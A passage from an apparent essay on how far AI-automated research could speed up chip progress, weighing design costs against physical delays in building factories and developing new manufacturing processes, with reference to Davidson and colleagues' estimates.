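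Cheaper design work alone would not lower chip prices much. A new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years of work, which cost $900 million at $300,000 each. Spread over three million chips, that is $300 per chip, or about 1 percent of a B200's estimated price. AI would make a large difference only if it found better designs, materials or manufacturing methods than people would have found in the same time.

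### What research effort cannot hurry

Some of the work has to happen in factories and laboratories. TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new process to high-volume production. Suppose it takes six, and thinking accounts for half of that time. If AI did the thinking ten times faster, the project would still take 3.3 years, and it would take three even if the thinking took no time.

Getting a new factory into production is slow even when a company already knows how to make the product. TSMC has finished constructing its second Arizona factory, which is for "3 nm" chips, but the City of Phoenix says volume production should begin only in 2027. Testing a new process takes time too. If each round of experiments takes three months and depends on the results of the last, ten rounds take two and a half years. AI could choose better experiments, predict some results and run more tests in parallel,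 but engineers would still have to make and measure the devices.

Davidson and colleagues accept that these delays exist. They expect chip research to be harder to automate than software research because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another, and because experiments have to be done in the physical world. But they also expect AI to shorten the delays, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories. As evidence that fast growth is physically possible, they note that a population of fruit flies, including their brains, can double in days, though this falls far short of showing that a chip factory could do the same.

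The delays are much shorter for a new chip design that uses an existing process. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a factory can start making a new design within weeks, but would need about a year to produce as many chips as are already in use. AI could therefore speed up design improvements well before it speeds up new manufacturing processes. At the recent rate, the tenfold gain that Dally expects from better designs would take about seven years. If AI found the same improvements in two years, price-performance would rise quickly for a while, but further gains would then depend on new factories or new kinds of hardware.
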